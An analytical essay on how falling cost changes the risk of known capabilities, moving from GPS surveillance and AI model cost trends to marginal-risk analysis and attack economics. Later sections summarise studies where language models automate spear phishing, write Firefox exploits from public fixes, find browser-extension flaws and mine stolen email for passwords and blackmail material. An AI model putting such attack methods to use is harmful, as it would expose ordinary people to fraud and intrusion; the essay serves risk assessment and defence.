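# How Falling Cost Changes the Risk of a Known Capability

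## What it means for a capability to become cheap

The police can secretly follow a suspect's car with a team of officers in five cars, placed so that one can keep up whichever way the driver turns. They can also attach a small GPS device to the car and read its position off a screen. Both methods produce the same record of where the car went, but the team has to stay on the road for as long as the tracking lasts, while the device takes two officers about an hour to install and another hour to remove. Bankston and Soltani (2014) compared the two methods in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* after a US Supreme Court case about such a device, in which Justice Samuel Alito wrote that long surveillance used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken".

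A capability is something a person or system can reliably do, regardless of cost, such as tracking a car or finding a flaw in software. Cheapening is a fall in the full cost of using an existing capability, and diffusion is the capability's spread to more users over time. People disagree about how much cheapening matters for safety. Some think it only adds more of a risk that societies already know and usually absorb. Others think a low enough price can turn a familiar risk into a different one, because far more people can act, or the same people can act on a far larger scale. This dispute has practical consequences for artificial intelligence because some rules cover only the largest models or their developers, while the abilities of earlier models keep getting cheaper.

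### The parts of a cost

The cost of a capability includes money, skill, time, equipment and the risk of being caught, and people often trade one for another. A single officer on foot is the cheapest way to tail a suspect, but the longer the job lasts, the more likely the suspect is to recognise the officer. Using five officers multiplies the wage bill by five, mainly in exchange for a lower risk of discovery.

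When one part of a capability's cost falls, another part can still limit its use. In the 1980s US police used radio beepers, transmitters that agents could hide in a car and follow from a few miles behind. A beeper cut the team from five agents to two, but those two still had to drive after the suspect day and night. GPS removed the need to follow the car. Labour is still most of the cost, though. Bankston and Soltani estimate that a month of GPS tracking costs $240, of which $200 pays the officers who install and remove the device.

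One part of a capability's cost can also fall while another rises. In June 2026 Google released an AI model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, but the AI boom had already driven up the price of memory, as Ars Technica's *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model* (2026) noted.

### Training a model and running it

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on huge amounts of text or images, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. Running the model, or inference, means using those parameters, without changing them, to compute an answer to a request. The developer pays for training once, but each request costs someone money to run.

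Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication, used to train a model. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*).

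A frontier model is among the most capable in existence at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. An on-device model runs on a phone, a laptop or a single consumer graphics card, without a remote server. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) tested a model that is both open-weight and on-device, a free 17-gigabyte file from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a well-equipped laptop. Open-weight models as a group trail the leading closed models by less than a year, according to the International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

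The cost of running a model depends mainly on how many parameters it has (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*), so the most direct way to lower it is to get the same ability from fewer parameters. In April 2026 Alibaba reported that a new model with 27 billion parameters beat its own earlier model of 397 billion on the major coding tests. The new model's file is 55.6 gigabytes, compared with 807 for the older one (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.6-27B*). The new model therefore needs less memory, but it does more arithmetic for each word, because the older model used only 17 billion of its parameters at a time.

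Developers can also store each parameter less precisely, which is called quantization. According to The Decoder, this means using 8, 4 or even 2 bits for each number instead of the usual 16 or 32. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Willison, 2025) reproduces Google's figures for one of its models with 27 billion parameters, which takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 14.1 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the numbers after training often makes the answers worse, so Google now simulates the rounding during training, which lets the parameters adjust to it. The company used that method and a special format for phones to shrink one small model to one gigabyte, according to its *Gemma 4 QAT models*.

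Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Somebody still has to pay for the larger model, but users of the small one pay only to run it.

If the cost of running a model falls tenfold, a user can run one ten times larger for the same money. Developers who want the most from their compute increase training data in proportion to model size, so Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a model ten times larger represents about a hundred times the training compute. The gain ends when the user can afford to run the largest model available.

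### How falling cost spreads a capability

Pilz and colleagues set out a small formal model of cheaper training, which they adapted from earlier work on data. A developer has i dollars to spend on compute. Hardware price-performance, f_h, converts dollars into operations, so the compute budget is b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts operations into performance, such as accuracy on a test, so p = f_a(b). Putting one inside the other gives:

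p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, as manufacturers sell more operations per dollar and researchers find training methods that need fewer operations. Any sum i therefore buys higher performance next year than it does this year, which is the *performance effect*.

The *access effect* is the fall in the cost of reaching a given level of performance. It follows from the fact that a fixed sum buys more performance over time. Suppose a certain level of performance costs $1 million today. Next year $1 million will buy a higher level, and since performance rises with spending, some smaller sum will be enough to reach the original one. On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve has moved up, which for a rising curve is the same as moving left.

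The paper's historical example is an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures by what they show. Training one to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. InfoQ (2022), reporting on an annual survey of the field, gives the fall as a factor of 223. Two long-run trends in the paper nearly explain this fall. Operations per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years, a factor of four over the period. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for the same accuracy every nine months, a factor of about forty. Together they give a factor of roughly 160, mostly from the algorithms. The cost of training language models has also fallen. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), put the cost of training one to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026.

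### Why the leaders can stay ahead

Suppose a model gains some capability, X, once its performance passes a fixed level. Pilz and colleagues imagine a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a firm with a moderate budget and an individual with very little. At first none of them can reach X. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches it, then the moderate firm, and eventually the individual. But each improvement also lifts the large company. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, illustrates how the leader may already have a more dangerous capability, Y, by the time the moderate firm has X. The leader can therefore stay ahead while X spreads, and a government that watches only the distance between leaders and followers will miss how many people can now do X.

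The model makes some strong simplifying assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues later relax. It holds each actor's spending constant, but frontier spending has risen sharply. The compute for GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. It also assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, but leading developers increasingly keep theirs secret. Correcting these two assumptions widens the leading developers' lead. Finally, the model assumes that people can use only the AI systems they have trained themselves. Without that assumption, capabilities spread much faster.

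A performance ceiling is a level beyond which more compute adds little, either because the training data contain nothing more to learn or because extra accuracy has no use. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered since. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades for the leader while the access effect continues, so everyone else catches up.

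Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They compare two developers who both benefit from better chips and algorithms, one with a fixed budget and the other with a budget that also grows exponentially. If the measure of performance has an upper bound and never falls as compute grows, their performance gap shrinks to zero in the long run. If the measure has no upper bound, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly.

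How much a larger budget helps depends a lot on what one measures. Chess programs may keep improving with more compute for a long time, and the stronger program will keep beating the weaker. But any budget smartphone can defeat the world champion, so the best programs' lead has no value to someone who only wants to beat humans. Fogelson and colleagues think some dangerous capabilities are similar. Most of the harm may become possible once a model can reliably automate a phishing campaign (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords, for instance), and developers with small budgets may eventually reach that level. The number of targets an attacker can hit and the speed of the attack have no such obvious ceiling, so a larger budget may remain an advantage there.

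A developer with a fixed budget can take years to start catching up with one whose spending keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues compare two hypothetical developers that start at $1,000, one that stays there and one that multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. On their main assumptions, the gap in how well the developers' models predict text widens for a little over three years before it narrows. With an older estimate of the returns to compute, it widens for about ten. They are also unsure whether the result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, rather than from a fixed body of human text. This is a major limitation because developers now use both methods routinely.

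### Training, running and copying

As training gets cheaper, more people can build a model with capability X from scratch. They still need data and good engineers, so a lack of skill may hold them back even when they can afford the compute. Some specialised models never needed much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon.

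When a model becomes cheaper to run, more people can use one that somebody else has trained, and use it more often. Much of this use happens through hosted services, where the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can charge for each request and build in safeguards against misuse, and it keeps that control however low the price falls.

Copying released weights avoids the cost of training. After Meta published the parameters of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, anyone could get a copy, including people who could never have paid to train the model, and Meta could not take the copies back. The individual in the example above could reach X on the day of such a release, without waiting for several rounds of falling costs. Stealing weights also avoids the training cost, which is why Pilz and colleagues count industrial espionage by competitors, states or major terrorist groups as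 another route of diffusion.

A copy of a model is of little use to someone who cannot run it. Few people own a machine that can hold an 807-gigabyte model, but far more can run a 17-gigabyte one. Willison got the small Alibaba model to build a working web tool offline, on a laptop, from a single request. It was slow, though. The model produced 15 to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, against 74 and 184 for two of OpenAI's hosted models, and at its default setting it spent 21 minutes on one drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. Someone with a harmful purpose might accept the wait, because a model that runs offline has no provider who could notice the requests, and the risk of being caught therefore falls along with the price.

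## When a lower price makes a new kind of risk

A cheap offline model may only let someone do what a skilled professional could already do. Whether the risk is then new or only larger depends on what "new" means, and people who write about AI safety use the word in more than one way. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that AI can change the risks of misuse in kind and in degree. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a harm is "net new" if nobody could bring it about with older tools, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost", so a lower price alone can be enough. But OpenAI reserves its top rating, Critical, for capabilities that create a "qualitatively new threat vector" without precedent, and gives the lower rating, High, to those that greatly increase existing risks.

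### A test for newness

A risk is new in kind if it defeats a protection that used to be sound, for some reason other than an increase in the same threat. The protection may be a defence, a law or an estimate of how much harm to expect. To test whether a fall in price has created such a risk, an analyst names the protection, writes down what had to be true for it to work, and asks whether more of the same protection would be enough.

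If cheaper crowbars double the burglaries in a town, the risk has grown but is still the same kind of risk. Extra patrols can bring burglaries roughly back to their earlier level, and an insurer can correct its estimate of losses by doubling it. A lower price creates a new kind of risk when it removes a condition that the defense relied on. Suppose the town's safes were secure because only one locksmith could open them, and the police knew who that was. Once a $20 tool lets anyone open a safe, assigning a second officer to watch the locksmith won't protect the safes from everyone else.

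The test is less clear when a defence fails because there is too much work. If a fake image costs almost nothing to make and takes an investigator an hour to examine, hiring enough investigators would solve the problem in theory, but no government would do it. It seems reasonable to count a defence as lost once nobody would pay to restore it, although the answer then depends partly on budgets.

A fall in price can defeat a protection by four routes:

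- More targets become worth attacking. A fraudster who has to research each victim by hand will choose rich ones, so a person with modest savings can sensibly assume that nobody will bother. If software does the research for a few cents, the fraud may pay for itself even against small savers, and the assumption is wrong.
- More people become able to act. A central bank can keep an eye on the few engravers skilled enough to forge its notes. It cannot watch everyone who has access to a good colour copier, and with enough such people even a rare motive will turn up somewhere.
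- Use shifts from selected cases to everyone, all the time. A shop assistant can follow only one or two customers around the shop and so needs some reason to pick them. A camera records every customer all day, under the same rule that lets staff keep an eye on people.
- The points where someone could check or stop the use disappear. People who took photographs on film usually handed it to a shop for developing, where an employee might notice evidence of a crime. With a digital camera and a home printer, nobody else sees the pictures.

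*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on how criminals and hostile states might use AI, classifies these changes differently. It predicts that cheaper attacks will mean more attackers, more frequent attacks and more targets worth attacking, but lists all of these under "expanding existing threats". It reserves "new threats" for attacks that no human could carry out or that exploit flaws specific to AI systems. This classifies threats by technique, but a familiar technique can defeat an old protection once it becomes cheaper. For example, attackers used to have to choose between tailoring a fraudulent message to one person and sending a generic one to millions. Advice to distrust generic messages no longer protects people if attackers can tailor a message to each of those millions.

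### The argument from cost

Much of people's protection comes from the effort it takes to harm them. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls this a latent structural constraint, meaning a difficulty that nobody designed as a safeguard but that keeps an activity rare. Court files, for instance, may contain social security numbers and bank details. When the files were on paper, finding those details meant visiting the records office, making several requests to a clerk and searching thousands of pages. Few people would go to that trouble, so the privacy of the files did not depend on a law.

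Legislators have little reason to notice a protection like this while it works. Surden therefore warns against treating the absence of a law as a decision to leave people unprotected. Justice Alito made a similar point in the Supreme Court's GPS case, writing that people had assumed the police "simply could not" record a car's every movement for a very long period (quoted by TeachPrivacy).

The cost of an activity can fall without any new idea about the activity itself. Court files became easier to consult when courts put them on searchable websites, though nobody had invented a new way to read a document. Cost reductions often do involve new ideas, such as better training algorithms, but these are ideas about doing a known thing with fewer resources, and a government that looks only for new capabilities will miss them.

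When the cost disappears, so does the protection it provided, even though the law and the description of the technology stay the same. Surden compares this to the repeal of a privacy statute, except that everyone would know a repeal had taken away a right, while search costs fall without a legislative vote. Courts can struggle to deal with the change even when they see it. In *United States v. Garcia* (2007), a federal appeals court acknowledged that GPS tracking differed qualitatively from older methods because it made "wholesale surveillance" possible. The court still held that attaching a tracker to a suspect's car was not a search under the Constitution, so the usual limits on searches did not apply.

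Surden also argues that such protections tend to fail abruptly. A speeding fine only discourages drivers, by an amount that depends on the penalty and the chance of having to pay it, whereas a device that caps a car's speed prevents speeding. On this view, high costs work like the device, so behaviour changes sharply once they are gone. This seems too strong, since a determined company could always have paid people to copy paper court files, and Surden elsewhere describes the erosion as gradual. The broader argument works just as well if the protection wears away slowly.

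Surden points out that high costs prevent harmless and useful acts along with harmful ones. Paper court files hid people's bank details, but they also hindered people who had good reason to study the courts. The loss of a cost barrier therefore doesn't prove that the barrier was worth having, but it is a reason to decide whether to replace it, perhaps with a law that covers only the harmful uses.

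### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the risk is new in kind, because harm rises smoothly with use. If ten times as many people commit a fraud, the victims lose about ten times as much, and no single extra fraud makes it a different kind of problem. On this view, any threshold is one that observers have chosen. Tracking one car for a day is ordinary policing and tracking every car permanently is mass surveillance, but nobody can say how many cars it takes to get from the first to the second.

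People may also call a risk new in kind because they lack good ways to describe its size. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) observes that privacy law has few ways to distinguish harms by magnitude, since in most cases it treats a person as either having suffered a violation or not. A sceptic could argue that lawmakers need better measures of degree, and that adding another category would repeat the mistake.

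History also supports the sceptic. Cheap cars gave ordinary people fast, heavy machines, cheap cameras let anyone photograph strangers, and photo editing let hobbyists make convincing fakes. All three did harm, and societies kept them anyway. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points to the number of smokers and of road collisions involving pedestrians in the United Kingdom, both of which rose and later fell. If most cheap tools go this way, the safest forecast is that the next one will increase a familiar harm and society will then adjust. Strict early rules would meanwhile deprive people of the tool's benefits.

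Cost may fall smoothly, but a smooth fall can still create a new kind of risk by defeating a protection, just as a river rising a centimetre an hour can still go over a flood wall. The point at which a given protection fails is a matter of fact, though the observer chooses which protection to consider. A claim that a risk is new in kind is therefore always relative to some protection, and a person who makes the claim should be able to name it.

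The historical record is also less comforting than it looks, because adjustment usually took work. Bernardi and colleagues attribute the fall in pedestrian deaths partly to speed limits and road safety campaigns, and only partly to more careful pedestrians. The need for new rules suggests that the old protections were no longer enough. "Absorbed" can also mean either that the harm fell or that people stopped expecting anything better. Alito foresaw both possibilities for surveillance (Reason, 2012). An alarmed public might demand new statutes, or people might "eventually reconcile themselves to this development as inevitable". Still, most price drops don't defeat any protection that people would miss, so the sceptic is right to put the burden of proof on those who claim a new risk.

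### Whether "people could already do this" is an answer

AI policy has a formal version of the sceptic's question, called marginal-risk analysis. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. According to the International AI Safety Report, there was broad agreement by January 2025 on judging openness this way.

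The analysis has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then gives evidence of what the models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those studies may still be right, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk.

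Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. The first was the automated search for flaws in software. They judged the marginal risk low for the models of early 2024, because attackers already had tools for this, there was no known evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. The second case was fake sexual images of real people. They judged the marginal risk considerable, even though Photoshop had made such images possible for years. Once a user has adapted an open model to depict a particular person, people with no editing skill can use it. Many such models run on a phone or laptop, where the developer cannot block requests.

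In both cases people could already do the thing in question, so that fact alone cannot determine how much risk a model adds. It rebuts the claim that a technology makes something possible for the first time, but not a claim about scale, which concerns how many people act, how often and against whom. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists several ways AI can increase the harm from attacks that are already possible. It can let novices take part, increase the number of attacks in a given time, make each step more likely to succeed and help attackers coordinate the steps. To rebut a claim about scale, the sceptic has to show that the capability was already about as cheap and easy to use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this stronger argument when it says that an open model adds little risk if it only replicates capabilities that are "already cheap and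 accessible elsewhere".

The analyst also has to express the increase in absolute numbers, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A hundredfold fall in price may therefore matter little if hardly anyone wants to use the capability at any price.

The choice of baseline matters even more when costs fall step by step. Suppose each of ten successive models makes a type of attack 20 percent cheaper than the one before. Each release looks like a small change, but together they cut the cost by 89 percent. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can seem incrementally safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable, and finds that developers use baselines inconsistently. Some developers' policies also let them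 weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that this could raise the total risk, partly because companies cannot easily judge each other's models. For open-weight models, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with the developer's previous open release, since nobody can effectively withdraw the weights later.

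Measuring against an older, fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it counts the whole fall in price against the newest model when earlier models caused most of it. Comparing a model with what is already available is informative for a decision about one release, but determining whether a risk has become new in kind requires comparing today's cost with the cost when the protection was sound.

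### Cheapening and the changes it resembles

An old protection can also fail because of a new discovery, a new combination of old tools, or greater ability at the same price. A discovery makes possible something that nobody could do before at any price, so one test is whether a rich government could have done it a year earlier. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that no team of people, however large, could choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm. Software that can do so therefore adds a capability. Making court files searchable on a website isn't a new capability in this sense, because a rich government could always have paid people to read them.

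Some new risks come from combining parts that already existed. If the parts had been just as affordable for years, the risk came from the idea of combining them rather than from a lower price. Often both contribute, as with hobby drones that carry explosives.

A capability gets cheaper when a later model can do the same things for less. When ability rises at constant price, the same money instead buys a better result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in which each model may use 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 steps and never completed the attack. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, averaged 22 and completed it in two of ten attempts. OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra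 was also about greater ability.

Most real cases combine a lower price with an improved ability, and two hypothetical questions help separate the causes. The first is whether the protection would have failed if only the price had fallen, and the second is whether it would have failed if only the ability had improved. If only the first answer is yes, the lower price explains the failure. If both answers are no, the failure required both changes, and a policy that reverses either one may be enough to restore the protection.

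For the amount of harm, Anterola and colleagues use a simple formula:

expected harm = N × P × h

The expected harm in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. With 100 attempts, a 10 percent chance of success and $1 million of harm per success, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If a lower price raises the number of attempts to 1,000, it rises to $100 million. If better ability doubles the chance of success instead, it rises to $20 million. Both changes together raise it to $200 million. Of that $190 million increase, $90 million would have come from the lower price alone and $10 million from better ability alone. The other $90 million arises only when both happen, so it makes no sense to credit it to either.

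Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. They set it at 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for vetted customers. It can exceed 1 for open weights, which users can copy and strip of safeguards. Their numbers are illustrative guesses, but the factor lets the estimate account for the loss of a checkpoint even when the model's ability stays the same.

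A lower price can raise P as well as N, so a rise in P does not always mean that models have become more capable. In the network test, models did up to 59 percent better with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, with no sign of a plateau. If tokens became ten times cheaper, an attacker with the same budget could therefore succeed more often with the same model. To find out what caused a higher success rate, one would have to give the old model the larger number of tokens and see whether it does as well as the new one.

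## Attacks that become worth making

Someone who attacks for money has a reason to go ahead only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a success brings in V and every attempt costs c, the condition is:

pV > c

An attack is worth making only if the victim would lose at least c/p, the cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and each costs $100, the attacker has no financial reason to target anyone who would lose less than $10,000. If software cuts the cost to $1, that threshold falls to $100.

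### Many more victims, a little more money

The number of people this exposes depends on the distribution of V. Wealth and many similar quantities roughly follow a power law, in which the number of people above a value v is proportional to 1/v^a. If a is 1, ten times as many people are worth at least $10,000 to the attacker as are worth at least $100,000. This example also assumes that nobody is worth more than $10 million to the attacker.

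Lowering the limit from $10,000 to $100 then makes about 100 times as many people worth attacking, but their total value rises only about 1.7 times, because each tenfold range of values holds the same total. For example, there are ten times as many people between $100 and $1,000 as between $1,000 and $10,000, but each is worth a tenth as much. There are three such ranges between the old limit and the cap and five between the new limit and the cap, so the total rises to five-thirds of what it was.

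If the attacker tries everyone above the limit and still succeeds 1 percent of the time, rich victims lose as much as before. But 99 of every 100 victims are now people who would not have been worth attacking before, and they bear 40 percent of the losses. The average loss per victim falls from about $69,000 to about $1,150, though losing $1,150 can hurt a poor household more than losing $69,000 hurts a rich one.

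The result depends heavily on the exponent. With the same fall in cost and the same cap, the increases are:

| Exponent | People worth attacking | Their total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 1.03 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 100 times |

If the exponent is well below 1, the richest targets hold nearly all the money, so cheaper attacks add many victims but hardly any losses. If it is well above 1, most of the money is in small amounts, and total losses rise sharply along with the number of victims. The difference matters a great deal to an insurer. Whatever the exponent, ordinary people who relied on not being worth the effort lose that protection.

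The calculation also uses the same probability of success, p, for every target. But banks and large firms usually have better defences than households, so households are more attractive targets than their savings alone would suggest.

### Why most people used to be safe

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet and many of them neglected basic security, yet only a small fraction seemed to be harmed each year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) explains this by attackers' costs. Doubling the number of targets hardly raises the cost of a mass attack, such as a spam campaign, but it doubles the cost of a targeted attack, which takes effort for each person. In both cases the revenue is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the share who fall for the attack (the yield) and V is the average loss per victim.

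One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. At the US minimum wage, that money would cover an hour of work on each of 386 targets. The spammer's reach is about 900,000 times greater, so a targeted attacker needs a higher yield, richer victims or both to make up the difference. Personal details do raise the yield. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16 percent of people and targeted ones fooled 72 percent. But that 4.5-fold increase makes up very little of the difference in reach. At the spammer's rate of return, it would justify spending less than three thousandths of a cent more on each email.

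The targeted attacker therefore needs victims worth far more than average and a way to recognise them. Everyone else was safe from tailored attacks, however weak their passwords. Herley writes that "most users never experience most attacks".

Profitable victims are hard to recognise. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, considers an attacker who could profit from one person in 10,000 and needs one success in 20 attempts to cover costs. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among other people. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among those without it. If attempts become a hundred times cheaper, one success in 2,000 is enough, and the sign need only be five times more common.

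In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) argues that the same problem explains the implausible stories in some scam emails. The stories put off people who would reply and take up hours of the scammer's time but never pay. A scammer whose software handles the replies has less reason to put these people off.

### What language models change

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that criminals could use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to attack many people at once and still tailor the attack to each victim, because a model can do the tailoring without a person's help. The paper calculates the value of an exploit, a working way to use a software flaw, as the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. A program with a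 thousandth as many users as another costs less to attack, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have mostly left little-used software alone.

Carlini and colleagues had a model examine 200 little-used add-ons for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. The researchers judged this too expensive to attract criminals, since even companies with millions of users pay an average of only about $500 for a report of this type of flaw. The $270 also excludes the researchers' time, some of which they spent on 35 false alarms.

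They also tested whether a model could find valuable secrets in stolen data, using half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. Conventional software cost $1.50 to run and found just over 300 passwords, but about three in ten of its hits were wrong. Language models cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, with fewer than one in twenty wrong. A stronger model also identified an employee who was having an affair, a secret a blackmailer could use. Running that model on the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars, so a blackmailer who found only one such secret would have needed to get that much from a single victim to break even.

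Carlini and colleagues expected falling prices to change these calculations. GPT-4o mini already found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of its launch price. In *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW said that by August 2026 cheaper models were "providing net value at a cheaper price" in hacking tests. Users can afford to run a cheap model many times on the same problem, which sometimes lets it outperform a better one. Six months earlier this did not work because the cheap models went off track in long tasks, so the lower price became useful only once the models were good enough to benefit from extra attempts.

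### Trials of automated phishing

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent harmless phishing emails to 101 people and counted how many clicked. The participants were recruited around universities, expected to receive targeted marketing, and were randomly divided into four groups. An ordinary scam email got 12 percent of its group to click, and one written by human experts got 54 percent. Emails that an AI system researched and wrote on its own also got 54 percent, and AI emails with some human help got 56 percent.

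With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the software and the experts. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the software tailored every message. But the difference from the ordinary scam is large enough to take seriously. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences, if the attacker can recover the cost of building the system.

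*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, with 7,700 people, in which the software started with only an email address. The tailored messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three cents each. Attackers used to reserve such messages mostly for finance directors and system administrators, according to Phishing Tackle, a security-training company. The $2,800 that once paid for an hour's work on each of 386 people would now pay for about 93,000 tailored messages.

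Generating the text may be the smallest part of the cost. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts text generation at 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email. But even at three cents, a tailored message costs thousands of times more than a spam email in Herley's example. Tailoring pays only if the extra clicks bring in more than three cents per message sent, and many clicks never lead to a theft.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge AI-written phishing emails at four levels of personal detail, from the name of their workplace up to a shared project with a named colleague. Each extra level raised the odds that someone would choose to open the link by 28 percent, which roughly doubles the odds from the lowest level to the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Among people who would not open the link,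 more detail meant that fewer would report the email and more would delete it, which would leave a security team with fewer warnings. The participants had supplied the facts themselves and knew that every message was fake, so the study is better evidence of what makes an email convincing than of how often a real attack would work.

### Breaking into Firefox for $1,000

Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, may publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update. In the meantime, an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether a cheap model could do this. They gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released by the company Z.ai in August 2026, up to 48 hours for each of six recent Firefox versions. It produced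 a working exploit for all six, at about $1,000 of computing each, and the fastest took 12 hours. Opening a malicious web page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on a user's computer.

The $1,000 excludes the cost of building the test environment and running early trials, which brought the total to over $100,000. About $100,000 spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. A criminal group starting from nothing might face similar costs, but Firefox has about 200 million users, so even $100,000 comes to a twentieth of a cent per user. The group would still have to get people to visit the page before they received the update.

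Skilled attackers could already exploit such gaps. The main change was that doing so took less skill. According to the AI company Anthropic, building the exploit has historically been the step where experts were scarcest. Its model Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones on such tasks by only six to seven months, so people without access to the leading companies' models soon had similar help.

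### What may stay scarce

A thief with someone's bank password still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive stolen funds and send them on in a form that nobody can recall. Thieves can use each mule only once or twice. Herley considers recruiting mules the limiting factor in password theft, and takes the very low price of stolen passwords on criminal markets as a sign of this.

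If collecting from each successful attack costs m, the smallest loss that makes a victim worth attacking rises from c/p to c/p + m. With m at $500, the fall in c from $100 to $1 lowers this limit from $10,500 to $600, so only about 17 times as many people become worth attacking, rather than 100 times as many. However cheap the attack gets, the limit cannot fall below $500. A fixed supply of mules would protect ordinary people even better, because thieves would use the few they had on the richest accounts.

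This objection is strong for bank fraud but weaker for extortion, where the victim sends the money. Carlini and colleagues say Bitcoin changed the economics of malicious software by making illicit payments easier. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, have also moved beyond the richest targets. *Long tail of potential data breach victims* (2011) forecast that criminals would pursue small and medium-sized firms in bulk, and a note added later reports that ransomware has hit such firms disproportionately hard.

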